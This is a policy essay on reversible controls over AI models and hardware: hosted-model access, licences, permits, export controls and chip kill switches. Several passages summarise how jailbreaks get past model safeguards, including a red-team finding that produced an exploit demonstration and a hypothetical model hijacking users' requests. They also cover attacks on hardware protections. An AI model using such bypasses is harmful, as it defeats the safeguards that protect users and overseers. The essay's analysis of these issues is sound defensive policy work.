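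In a crisis, a developer can often give defenders most of what they need without publishing model weights. After the July attack, Hugging Face recommended that providers keep the safeguards on hosted models and that organisations have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work the hosted ones refuse. Commey suggests the same for national incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure, and says the vetted model need not be public. During a wave of ransomware, a developer could give hospitals copies of such a model under an agreement to delete them afterwards, though it would have to trust each hospital to do so.

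## Switching off access to a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can restrict what a hospital uses the model for, or cut off its access, without relying on the hospital to delete anything. Providers did both in 2025 and 2026. Cutting off access was quick, but it was harder to keep it off or to make the loss matter to customers who had alternatives.

### Lending the tool and keeping the file

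Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that an AI model is both information and a tool. Publishing the weights gives users both, while hosting the model lends them only the tool, which he compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Sharing only part of the file is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The file was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

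Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Laboratories that print DNA to order have a similar arrangement, in which they can screen each order and the customer never gets the machine.

Some use controls are much easier to reverse than others. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could leave medical text out of the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. With vetting, it can admit those customers during an epidemic and end their access afterwards without retraining the model.

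Shevlane presents the ability to change course as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only once they are irreversible.

### From a filter to withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts a host's options into limits on users, frequency of access, features and uses, with shutdown as the last resort. Much of it comes from how security teams respond to break-ins. The table rearranges the main options by how much customers lose.

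| Control | What the provider does | Who loses something | How the provider reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks certain requests or sends them to a weaker model | People who make those requests, and some whose harmless requests look similar | Adjusts the filter |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of requests in a given time | Heavy users, especially automated ones | Raises the cap |
| User tier | Reserves some capabilities for approved users | Everyone outside the tier | Approves more users |
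| Account removal | Ends one customer's access | That customer and the people who use its products | Reopens the account |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model off the service | Every customer | Redeploys the model, ideally after outside tests |

In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour after a long safe period. Programs that run the model in a loop, which used to stall within minutes, now work well, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, that cannot do without the service. It can act quickly because it already has a list of these customers. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other controls, it lifts the cap again.

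Much of the framework concerns this kind of preparation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set thresholds for action in advance and to write the right to restrict a model into their contracts. In another of their cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking for approval. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the scheme and adds that it depends on continuous logging.

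The real examples of withdrawn models available in 2023 were small. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days, so few people had come to rely on either. Providers have since automated part of the process. O'Brien and colleagues describe fallback to an older model as something to arrange with customers, but it can now happen for a single request without the customer doing anything. Filtering has also become a larger operation with its own drawbacks. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the filters, and it admitted that customers disliked this.

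The framework was also meant for companies deciding about their own models, but a government insisted on the largest withdrawal of 2026 over the company's objections.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cyber-security. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the public version's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security holes in a program. Anthropic also set them to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

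The margin is there because people find jailbreaks, which are ways round the filters. A minor jailbreak gets a user into the margin, where little harm is possible. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model immune, so it tries to ensure that jailbreaks are either minor or take a lot of resources to find.

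OpenAI also separates users by tier. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the company planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak.

An access tier, like the one for 400 security teams in the invented example, is probably the most reversible way to relax a safeguard on a capable model. But the provider has to know who its customers are, and in June 2026 Anthropic didn't know enough about its own.

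### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released both versions on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received an export control directive from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either version, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

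The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it suspended both versions for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that developers and their customers consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

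Anthropic's other models kept working. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions moved to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or to the user's default model. Sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error, and software that called the model directly stopped working until developers switched it to another one.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude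 Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the suspension kept very little from an attacker willing to use a different model.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In a letter to the company quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, presumably came back first because it had a short list of known users.

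By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. It had not changed the model itself (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls*, 2026). The company had also made promises to the government, including earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluated both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the promises may have mattered as much as the classifier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

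The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so the temporary suspension led to a lasting restriction. That tradeoff may be reasonable, but it inconveniences programmers because of a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, was no more dangerous than what older models already offered.

To make the next decision less arbitrary, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scoring system for jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. O'Brien and colleagues had asked for thresholds of this kind in 2023. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, but a company that scores jailbreaks of its own model needs someone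 else to check the scores.

The suspension shows that a host can undo a worldwide release in an evening. It is weaker evidence that a host could as easily withdraw a model people depend on. Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that product was three days old, the same age as Galactica when Meta withdrew it. Few hospitals or banks could have built anything on the product in that time.

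### OpenAI's deadline for Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from several companies. It had been an OpenAI customer for nearly four years when SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, bought it in August 2026. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed to stop supplying its models on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, it said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said the contract let it cancel only within a limited period after a change of owner. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost that right.

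OpenAI combined two of the controls in the table. Existing models would stay available for 11 weeks, the longest notice the contract allowed, but Cursor would get no new ones. OpenAI said one reason was its new level of accountability for how people used Astra. Even the full cutoff would have left some access, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), because programmers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor for some features or install OpenAI's own coding extension inside it.

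OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool will keep OpenAI's models and that more developers and businesses will get Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and OpenAI said it had also improved its own safeguards.

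The deadline may have worked as leverage, as expiry dates did for members of Congress who wanted limits on surveillance. OpenAI threatened to leave and came back with better terms. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's less flattering speculation that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular product while trying to raise its revenue before a stock-market listing. The two companies have published neither the financial terms nor much detail about the protections, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth. OpenAI considered it unsafe to give this customer Astra in August but was supplying it by December, with the same owner in charge.

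### Cutting off a customer at war

Microsoft faced a harder case because its customer was an army at war. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft bars customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it opened a review.

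On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The evidence included the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit in the ministry, rather than closing the ministry's account. Smith did not name the unit, but the press identified it as Unit 8200. He said that Microsoft's cyber-security work for Israel would continue.

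The customer seems to have been ready for the cutoff. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this, so the data's destination remains uncertain, although Microsoft's withdrawal is well established. The cutoff enforced Microsoft's rule on its own servers, but there is little reason to think it stopped the surveillance.

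Microsoft was enforcing a standing rule, which differs slightly from ending an agreed exception, but this is still the clearest recent case of a large provider withdrawing services from a military customer during a war. Pressure from its employees and the press contributed to the withdrawal. Israel had apparently foreseen such pressure when it bought cloud services from other companies.

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a contract called Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. Israeli officials said at the time that its terms would prevent the companies from ending the service in response to a boycott. In October 2025 the same three outlets, drawing on leaked documents, reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if the government breaks their ordinary terms of service, and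 sets financial penalties for doing so. The outlets also reported that officials had worried the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders.

The contract's existence and approximate value are public, but its text is not. The evidence for the clause against suspension therefore comes from the leaked documents and the earlier official statements. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations, but that denial does not show whether the clause exists. Israel's finance ministry said the companies had strict contractual duties and declined to discuss them.

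O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve, in every contract, the right to restrict a model. If the reporting is right, the companies promised Israel the opposite, giving up part of their power to cut off access four years before a case tested Microsoft's power to do so. A government has good reason to ask for such a clause in peacetime, when a competing bidder might accept it.

### What a cutoff cannot reach

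A provider that withdraws a model may break products that people rely on. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could cause deaths, and they expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers build on them. They propose requiring critical customers to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. The same requirement would suit a temporary relaxation. If a provider gives hospitals a stronger cyber-security model for 90 days, it could require each hospital to keep its old procedures working, so that withdrawing the model on day 90 would not leave the hospital defenceless. Hospitals would still have a strong case for an extension if there were a second wave of attacks, but the provider could decide whether to grant it.

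Rivals may replace the service before the customer feels its loss. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). Within hours of OpenAI's notice, an Anthropic co-founder said his company would increase the computing power behind Claude on Cursor. No one suggested that Cursor had misused a model, so Anthropic had no safety reason to refuse. But a customer removed for misuse could also switch providers unless providers told one another why they had closed the account. O'Brien and colleagues worry that cautious companies will lose money to careless ones, and they recommend sharing information about incidents. Open models make even this sharing ineffective after some months, because no provider can refuse a customer who downloads the weights.

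A company can also copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary use, by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. Developers call this distillation. Musk admitted during his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had done this with OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). The copy is usually partial. Providers can slow the process by limiting how many requests each customer sends, as Shevlane suggests, and by watching for unusual patterns. But once a rival has trained its model, closing its account does not remove the abilities it copied.

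A developer cannot switch off access to a model that runs on systems the customer controls. In May 2025, before the Azure reports, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Shevlane describes a partial substitute, a licence key that expires, so that the software stops working unless the developer issues a new one. Access then ends by default, but a skilled customer may be able to disable the check. Some developers try to avoid the problem by refusing to hand over the model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company deploys its models to the Pentagon through the cloud and keeps full control of its safeguards. Claude Gov, which Anthropic supplies to American agencies for classified work, has raised the same question of who controls a model once the military depends on it.

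### Who holds the switch

Supporters of open weights object that a few companies get to decide who may use advanced AI, and this objection applies directly to structured access. Those companies also compete with some of their customers and don't have to explain most of their decisions.

Shevlane answers that handing out the technology would not hand out power equally. Anyone may own handcuffs, but only the police can lawfully arrest people with them, and an office worker can't use AI surveillance software on the boss. Wide access may therefore help those who already have authority, money or data. He also distinguishes two meanings of "democratising" AI, letting many people use it and giving people a collective say in how others use it. Publishing the weights lets more people use the model but weakens their collective say, because a community cannot enforce a rule about a file that everyone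 has. He would keep the ability to switch off access and put it under public rules, with governments or independent bodies deciding who gets access to what.

In June 2026, the US government intervened with a letter that gave no details, and customers around the world lost access for 19 days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the pause had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. He pointed to a British government investment of £1.1 billion in AI chips. If a hospital in Leeds uses a model hosted by an American company, at least two parties, the company and the US government, can cut off its access, and the hospital has no influence over either. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts.

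Customers have few rights when a provider cuts off their access to a model. Cursor had 11 weeks' notice because its contract provided for it, whereas Fable 5's users had none. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

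Giving everyone advance notice would defeat the purpose of an emergency cutoff, since an attacker would use the time. Requiring reasons afterwards would interfere much less. For example, a government's suspension order could lapse after two weeks unless the authority published its grounds and an independent body agreed with them. The same body could hear complaints from customers whose accounts a provider had closed. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but the Amazon report concerned vulnerabilities that Anthropic described as already known and minor, and Anthropic discussed it openly within weeks.

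Shevlane also suggests a central platform that would host models for many developers, where expert staff would decide who may use which capabilities under common standards. Companies like OpenAI would no longer make decisions about competitors' products, and small laboratories that cannot afford to run a controlled service would benefit. But the platform would also control access to many models, so a government could seek to have them all switched off with a single letter.

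## Licences that can be withdrawn

A provider that hosts a model can end a customer's access from its own servers, but a revocable licence has to govern things that somebody else holds. The grantor gives permission on certain conditions, names the breaches that could lead to its withdrawal, and keeps the right to end it. A state can suspend a driving licence in this way, but the suspension doesn't disable the driver's car. Most suspended drivers stay off the road because they fear the police or want the licence back.

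The effect of withdrawing a licence depends on what the holder still needs from the grantor. Someone who has downloaded an AI model may need nothing more from its developer, but a robotaxi company needs to use public roads every day.

### Meta's terms for Llama

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets anyone who accepts it use, copy, alter and redistribute the model worldwide for free, and makes a use policy part of the contract. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with weapons development, malware and the removal of the model's safety measures, and gives an email address for reporting violations.

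Under the Llama 3.2 agreement, Meta may terminate the licence if a user breaks any term, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* gives it the same right. Termination works only if Meta learns of the breach and finds out who is responsible, and the user then obeys. The Llama 3.2 agreement gives Meta no right to inspect anyone's computers, and it requires disputes to go to the California courts.

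A user who sues Meta or anyone else, claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property, automatically loses the licence on the day of filing. Other breaches, such as using Llama to plan an air strike, end the licence only when Meta notices and acts. Meta made termination automatic for the breach that threatens its own business, which is also the easier one to detect.

It is also not entirely clear what the duty to delete covers. Users own the modifications they make, but they must delete the Llama materials and "any portion thereof". A model that a user has trained further still consists of Llama's weights in altered form, so it probably has to be deleted too, though a user could dispute that.

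### Military users, with and without permission

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot on Llama (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). In a paper, six researchers, some from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100,000 military dialogue records. The result was ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering questions about operations. In another paper, two researchers at a Chinese aviation company with PLA ties described using Llama 2 in work on electronic-warfare jamming.

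A Meta policy director told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's policy. There is no public sign that Meta went further. A termination notice would probably not have achieved much, because the researchers already had the file and a Chinese military institute has little reason to fear a court in California. The researchers had also described their work openly in a paper, which suggests that they did not expect the licence to cause them trouble.

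The PLA's gain is less clear. The paper claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but it did not explain how the researchers measured this or whether anyone was using the tool. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice president for AI research, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". The licence failed to stop a forbidden use, but that use may have had little effect. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes Llama's military ban as a challenge to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* concludes from such cases that regulators should worry more about who can get the weights than about the legal terms attached to them.

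Within days of the Reuters report, Meta relaxed its ban. Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Scale AI, another of the contractors, was adapting it for tasks that included planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. The ban stayed in place for everyone else, and the 2025 policy for Llama 4 repeats it.

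According to Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Meta extended the exception in late 2024 to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the EU institutions. Meta said it would consider adding countries in consultation with the US government. Neither announcement gave an end date or a condition under which the exception would lapse.

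Kaplan presents it as an advantage that governments can download Llama and run it on classified systems or on devices in the field, without sending sensitive data to an AI provider. This also means Meta could not monitor or stop them if it withdrew the exception. Withdrawal might still work on a contractor like Lockheed Martin, which has auditors and lawyers and may want the next model. This helps somewhat, because a wartime exception mostly goes to users of this kind. It helps less when the user is the government itself, and the US government has sought licences that AI companies cannot revoke.

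### Terms that Meta dropped, and terms it kept

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on a user's own machine. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the model uses a standard open-source licence instead of a Llama licence. Its terms, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), grant a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence and contain no list of banned uses, so military use of Glimmer does not in itself breach them.

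Two months later Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open under a new licence of its own. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions limited commercial terms and extra safety training. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model.

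Meta should find the revenue rule far easier to enforce than a ban on warfare. A company that sells access has to advertise, has money a court can reach, and will probably want Meta's later models. A private user is almost impossible to detect. Meta promotes Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class that runs on two Apple desktop computers, so people can now run even a large model without leaving records in a data centre. Users who dislike Meta's terms can also use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose licences have no revenue limit.

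### Responsible AI Licences

Researchers and lawyers designed the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) as standard texts that any developer could adopt. BigScience, an international research project, used one for its language model BLOOM in 2022, and Stable Diffusion came out under another the same year. The Stable Diffusion version forbids using the model to give medical advice, to predict whether a person will commit a crime, or to make automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version, must pass on the restrictions too. In theory, the restrictions therefore cover copies of copies, but each new user learns of them only if the previous one followed this rule.

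Stable Diffusion's licence grants an irrevocable copyright permission, subject to its conditions. When Runway deleted version 1.5 in 2024, people who had followed the licence terms therefore kept their rights. The licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but a downloaded copy has no mechanism for doing so. No court appears to have enforced a RAIL licence against someone who misused a model.

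The terms still have some use. A hosting site can cite them when it removes a harmful version, and a company's lawyers may stop a project that breaks them. They influence people who want to comply, and those are the same people during an emergency.

Governments could keep more control over released weights by licensing the recipients. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists this among several options, along with official approval of a model's licence before release. An agency that licensed each firm would at least know who had the weights and could punish a firm that kept them after losing its licence. NTIA also lists drawbacks, including slower safety research and work moving to more permissive countries. Some commenters also argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights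 as speech.

### Cruise loses its permits

California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run a car without a human driver, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in one. In 2023 General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise had both. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet there, and Cruise agreed.

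On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service with immediate effect, citing an unreasonable risk to the public. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this account. The Public Utilities Commission suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise the same day.

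Cruise's driverless cars came off California's roads immediately, though the company could still test with a human at the wheel. Two days later, it paused driverless service in other states too. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before its driverless cars could return. It never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

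The suspension worked because every Cruise trip depended on something the state controls. The cars were also large, had number plates and drove past police officers all day, so Cruise could not have kept operating in secret. Its owner sold ordinary cars in California and would have been reckless to defy the regulator over a few hundred robotaxis. Passengers lost little, since they could take a taxi or ride with Waymo, Cruise's main rival. A regulator would find it much harder to suspend driverless ambulances during an epidemic.

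The DMV has no power outside California. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. The DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona. An AI company that loses a permit in one country can move a model abroad much more easily than Uber moved its cars.

### American licences for chips and chip plants

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. An export licence relaxes this safeguard, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets one.

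The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix needed relief immediately because they use American equipment to make memory chips in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. In October 2022 both received one-year exemptions. A year later BIS made the permission open-ended by widening their status as "validated end users", which lets approved sites receive listed equipment without a licence for each shipment. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from the end of December. It said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. According to press reports, the companies received approvals covering 2026 in the last days of December.

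The exemption went from temporary to indefinite after one year, and back to temporary after three. Now that approvals are annual, the companies lose their permission unless Washington renews it.

The threat to withdraw these approvals is credible because a chip plant can't run for long without spare parts, software and visiting engineers from a small number of suppliers. When the first controls took effect in October 2022, American equipment makers pulled their staff out of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, within days. YMTC kept making chips and found other suppliers for some of its needs, so its dependence was strong but not complete.

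Refusing a yearly approval would still be painful for Washington, because it would hurt companies from an allied country and help their Chinese competitors. It could also push up memory prices, which were already rising sharply by late 2025 as demand from AI data centres grew. Even if officials can credibly threaten to refuse upgrades, they may not be able to refuse spare parts.

The licences for Nvidia's AI chips changed more often. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the limits BIS set in October 2023. Those limits kept the H200, a much stronger chip, out of China.

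| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could not sell |
| July and August 2025 | Promised H20 licences, began issuing them, and asked for 15% of the revenue | Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying |
| December 2025 | President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the US | No immediate sales |
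| January 2026 | BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for chips like the H200 with case-by-case review | Nvidia could apply, subject to conditions that included a cap on volume and outside testing |

Eight months after stopping sales of the H20 to China, Washington offered China the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful by the performance measure in the US rules. A government that can withdraw a licence by letter can also restore it that way, and in this case the same administration did both. American permission wasn't enough to produce sales, though. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

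Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped another $2.5 billion of shipments. Buyers kept the chips already delivered. They can run them with electricity, cooling and software they already have, and American officials cannot visit a Chinese data centre uninvited to check how anyone uses them. Halting shipments still has an effect over several years, as chips break down and newer models demand more computing power, so it is a reasonable tool in a long competition but a poor one in a 90-day crisis.

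### Chips that stop without a new licence

Some researchers want to extend the licence to chips that have already arrived. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024), James Petrie proposes a check in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. A simplified version works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and installs firmware that demands a valid licence.
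2. A regulator issues a licence for that chip and a set amount of use, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The owner loads the licence, and the chip checks the signature itself, without an internet connection.
4. The chip keeps count of its use in protected memory. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one.

If the regulator does nothing, the restriction returns in the chip as well as on paper. Petrie's design needs firmware that the chip verifies before running, a way to stop owners from reinstalling an older version without the licence check, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has all three, and he thinks existing chips with these features could support licensing within a year. But owners would have to install the update, and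 a Chinese company whose chips already work has no reason to, so the scheme would mostly have to start with new chips.

Petrie and colleagues (2025) later proposed a more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A separate processor next to the AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A secure enclosure around both would detect tampering and disable the chip. The parties to an agreement could update the rules. This suits a temporary relaxation better than an on-off switch because they could restore one limit and leave the chip usable for everything else.

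A developer could protect a copy of a model in a similar way by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to hardware that proves it is running approved software. If the hardware had to request a new key every month, the developer could end access to a copy on the customer's own premises by withholding the key. During the invented ransomware wave, the developer could give hospitals copies for 90 days without having to trust them to delete the files afterwards.

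Companies have built several of the parts such a system would need. Nvidia's software for sharing one chip among several users slows down when it cannot obtain a licence. Google offers its Gemini models on customers' own servers, using hardware protection to keep the weights secret. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that can help locate a chip. No manufacturer is known to have sold an AI chip with the full offline licensing or FlexHEG design.

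### Attacks, costs and bills in Congress

Motivated owners do attack such limits. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast some graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one card, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had got round the restriction entirely. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors. With those keys, they could fake the proof that Nvidia's protection for AI chips was switched on. A developer would rely on that proof before sending a key.

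Petrie concedes that his firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that attacking thousands of chips reliably would be difficult and expensive. That is a fair point about attacks that require opening each machine, but a firmware flaw or theft of the regulator's signing key would be worse. A single flaw could unlock every chip of the same model. In 2022 hackers stole certificates that Nvidia used to sign its software, and criminals then used them to disguise malware.

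Honest owners can be harmed too. A hospital's system could stop because an official missed a deadline or a foreign government withheld a licence during a trade dispute. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would help hackers. Buyers may also refuse such chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied installing. If customers switch to Chinese chips, Washington loses the leverage that the licence was meant to provide. Petrie sees a benefit for sellers as well, because a chip that expires might be allowed into countries where an ordinary one is not.

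Congress has considered milder measures. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced AI chips within 180 days and report any that were diverted. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would give Congress time to block individual chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. A president could veto the blocking resolution, as Trump vetoed the one against his border emergency. Neither proposal would make a delivered chip stop working when its licence expired.

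## Use limits in military and government contracts

Any customer that dislikes an AI company's terms can buy elsewhere, but the US government can also order its contractors to stop using the company's products. In early 2026 it did both to Anthropic in a dispute over two limits on military use. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

### Claude Gov and its two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Many of the public details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out mostly undisputed facts.

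Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow certain values, running software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, this software only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

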